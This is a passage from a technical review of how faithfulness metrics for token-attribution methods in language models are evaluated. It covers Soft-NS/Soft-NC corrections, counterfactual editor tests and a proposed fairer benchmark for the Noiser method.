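| Grad-ELLM (their own) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second out of eight methods. They did well simply because their average was high, so the model still had most of the review to read. (In Huang and Chan's version of the test, a token either keeps its whole embedding or gets a zero vector, so "words kept" has a literal meaning.)

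To correct this, they choose a target average π and raise every score to a power α:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i^{\alpha}, \quad \text{with } \alpha \text{ chosen so that } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where m is the number of tokens. A power below 1 raises scores between 0 and 1, and a power above 1 lowers them. Neither changes their order. Here are two invented methods, both adjusted to π = 0.5:

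| Token | Method A | A adjusted (α = 0.75) | Method B | B adjusted (α = 0.34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "LeBron" | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| "sport" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| "James" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Before the adjustment, A would keep 1.7 tokens on average and B only 1.06. Afterwards, both keep two. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. These are some of their averages over five datasets:

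| Method | Soft-NS, Llama | Soft-NC, Llama | Soft-NS, Mistral | Soft-NC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Random scores now come last on Soft-NS for both models, as they should. On Soft-NC, the differences for Mistral are tiny, and several established methods do no better than random. Grad-ELLM has the best Soft-NC for both models, but Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each dataset using the same metrics, which gives it an advantage. Most methods beat random only when π is above about 0.5.

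ReAGent's results give reason to doubt Noiser's lead. Under the uncorrected metrics, *ReAGent* reported a similar lead for its own method, also largest on Soft-NC, where it scored 5.40 on LongRA against 1.87 for the next-best method. Under the corrected Soft-NC, ReAGent scores below random for Llama and level with random for Mistral. The correction may not fully explain this drop, because the two studies used different models and Huang and Chan ran ReAGent with far fewer steps to save time.

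Huang and Chan did not test Noiser, but their objection may apply to it in a different form. If Ghasemi Madani and colleagues rescaled every method's scores to add up to 1, as the answerability figures suggest, all methods have the same average score and none gains from a high one. But Soft-NC then depends heavily on how concentrated the scores are. On a 36-token prompt, the average score is 1/36, so random scores remove about 3 per cent of each embedding, and the model's output will hardly change. A method that gives "Japan" a score of 0.9 removes about 90 per cent of that word's embedding. A method that gives "Japan" only 0.2 would have a much lower Soft-NC, even if both methods ranked all the tokens in the same order.

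In the Soft-NS test, both methods would keep only the equivalent of about one token out of 36. That is close to an all-zero input, so neither would have much chance of beating random scores. This would produce Noiser's huge lead on Soft-NC and small lead on Soft-NS, and would also help explain why unbounded noise does so well. This is a conjecture, but anyone with the code could easily check it by squaring occlusion's scores, rescaling them and rerunning the metrics.

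Huang and Chan's correction would reduce this effect, since a low α flattens concentrated scores, as it did for method B. Applying it to Noiser would take some care, because a negative score can't be read as a probability. A score of exactly zero also stays at zero whatever power it is raised to, so a method that gives most tokens zero can never reach a high π.

The correction doesn't make the disturbed inputs any more normal either, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. Their results for Llama on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, show how odd these inputs can be. Every method's average Soft-NC was between 1.56 and 2.40, so zeroing some of the tokens changed the output more than zeroing all of them. One possible reason is that the all-zero input gave an answer close to the original, which makes H₀ small. But when they held the model's attention at its values for the normal input, the averages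 fell to between 0.57 and 0.70. Much of the change may therefore have come from disrupted attention on the disturbed input rather than from the missing words.

### Testing with fluent text

The alternative is to test the scores on inputs that people might actually write. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a second language model, the editor, to rewrite parts of a text so that it fits a given label. The test works as follows:

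1. The model under study classifies a text, for example as a positive review.
2. An attribution method picks the most important 10 per cent of the tokens.
3. The editor fills those positions with new words, aiming for the second most likely label.
4. If the classification doesn't change, the editor tries again with 20 per cent of the tokens, and so on up to 50 per cent.

An attribution method is considered more faithful when the editor has to change fewer tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used three editors and 200 texts from each of three datasets. They used two versions of Gemma 2B, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one general instruction-following model.

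They also measured how often the altered texts were out of distribution, which few evaluations do. They counted a text as out of distribution if the model under study found it less likely than 99 per cent of the original texts. These are the percentages for the general model on SST-2, averaged over replacing 10 to 50 per cent of the tokens:

| What replaces the top tokens | Chosen by gradient norm | Chosen by occlusion | Chosen by KernelSHAP |
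|---|---|---|---|
| The editors' words | 1.4 to 8.3 | 1.3 to 10.9 | 1.7 to 6.4 |
| Nothing (deletion) | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Nothing (attention blocked) | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| A mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| The unknown-word token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

The last two rows confirm the doubts about using mask tokens with models that read from left to right. The deletion row shows that deleting the tokens KernelSHAP chose produced strange text four times as often as deleting those gradient norm chose. A deletion test therefore isn't a fair comparison of the methods, even when each removes the same number of tokens.

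For the fine-tuned model, hardly any text counted as out of distribution, whichever replacement was used. This probably doesn't mean that the model handles broken text normally, because the measure relies on the model itself, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to such changes. The measure also covers only plausible text, sense (a), so it would need some adjustment before it could be applied to noised embeddings.

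With the smallest editor, changing the tokens chosen by gradient norm altered the fine-tuned model's answer for 67.5 per cent of SST-2 texts, compared with 56.5 per cent for occlusion, 22.5 per cent for random tokens and 18.5 per cent for integrated gradients. For the general model, the figures were 34.5 per cent for gradient norm, 29.5 per cent for occlusion, 21.0 per cent for random tokens and 23.5 per cent for integrated gradients. On news articles, no method consistently beat random tokens for the general model.

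The rankings of the attribution methods barely depended on which editor rewrote the text. For the general model, the rankings changed considerably with the other kinds of replacement. This supports the idea that fluent text makes a more reliable test, though the three editors had the same kind of training and may share biases.

A fluent editor can also change the answer through a word that the model never relied on. If an attribution method wrongly picks "a" as the most important word in the training example "a clear sense of purpose", the editor can write "no clear sense of purpose", and the classification may well change. The method then gets credit for finding an important word. This makes the test closer to a measure of Yin and colleagues' sensitivity, where a word counts as important if changing it could change the answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention a related risk, that the editor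 may exploit shortcuts in the model. They did not test Noiser, and their experiments cover only classification.

### A fairer test for bounded noise

A good test should show whether bounded noise gives more faithful scores and, if so, whether the bound is the reason. That requires comparing Noiser with methods that each differ from it in only one respect.

| Method to compare with Noiser | What the comparison shows |
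|---|---|
| The same noise at many fixed scales, up to k = 1 | Whether limiting the noise helps |
| The average effect of many random real words in place of each token | Whether noise is better than real words at the same cost |
| Occlusion | Whether the extra forward passes are worthwhile |
| Random scores | Whether any of the methods beats chance |

The second row is the most obvious omission from the published experiments. Noiser runs the model far more often than occlusion does, and averaging over those runs may by itself make its scores more reliable. Replacing each token with 20 different real words would take about as many runs as Noiser and would keep every embedding real.

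Every method's scores should have the same distribution, as well as the same average, before the methods are compared. The simplest way is to replace each score with a value set by its rank, so that the top token in every method gets the same value, the second token gets the same lower value, and so on. A method then can't gain an advantage from having scores that are high on average or concentrated on a few tokens. This throws away the relative sizes of the scores, so Huang and Chan's curves over π would be a useful second analysis. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) takes a similar precaution, perturbing the same number of distinct tokens for every explanation method and matching a random baseline to that number.

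The test inputs should be real text. An editor could rewrite the top-ranked words of the basketball prompt so that the model answers "football" instead. Since editors have their own biases, the test should also include a second kind of replacement, such as matched words chosen by hand. The results should include how often each method's altered texts are out of distribution. If these rates differ widely between two methods, their faithfulness scores are not comparable.

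Each prompt also needs its own random baseline, as in Basu and Chakraborty's framework, with perhaps 50 random sets of the same size. If a method beats all but b of M random sets, the p-value is (b + 1)/(M + 1). Beating 46 of 50 gives 5/51, or about 0.10, which is weak evidence, so conclusions have to be based on hundreds of prompts rather than a few striking examples.

For some prompts, we know in advance that certain words should matter little, and these prompts deserve a separate test. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) inserts irrelevant sentences into coding prompts, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and checks that they receive scores near zero. The distractors in LongRA serve the same purpose. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues found that Noiser gave them little weight and put more on the country and the word "capital" than the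 best rival methods did. This is encouraging, but concentrating the scores on a few words would also improve this result, so a fair comparison should use the words' ranks instead of their raw scores.

A method that gave every token a score of zero would pass such a test, so the test should also include words that must score highly. Zhang and Nanda's pairs of prompts provide them. If swapping only the athlete's name changes the model's answer, the model must have used the name.

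Madsen and colleagues offer a further criterion, agreement, which requires the scores to predict the effects of actual interventions to within a stated tolerance. To test Noiser this way, one could calculate its scores, then replace each token with several suitable words and check whether replacing the tokens with the highest scores changes the model's output most. If it doesn't, the noise scores may still measure something real about the model, but not what most readers mean by a word's importance.

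Finally, the test should measure how the noise changes the model's attention patterns and internal vectors, using the checks described earlier. The noise scales need to be close together, because a small increase can have a large effect. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, and a classifier mislabelled about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06, it mislabelled 85 per cent.

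If bounded noise works because it keeps inputs in distribution, faithfulness should be highest at the noise scales where the model's internal computation looks most normal, except for scales so small that chance dominates the scores. If faithfulness stays high at noise scales well above those that disrupt the attention patterns, Noiser may still be a good attribution method, but this explanation for its success would be wrong.
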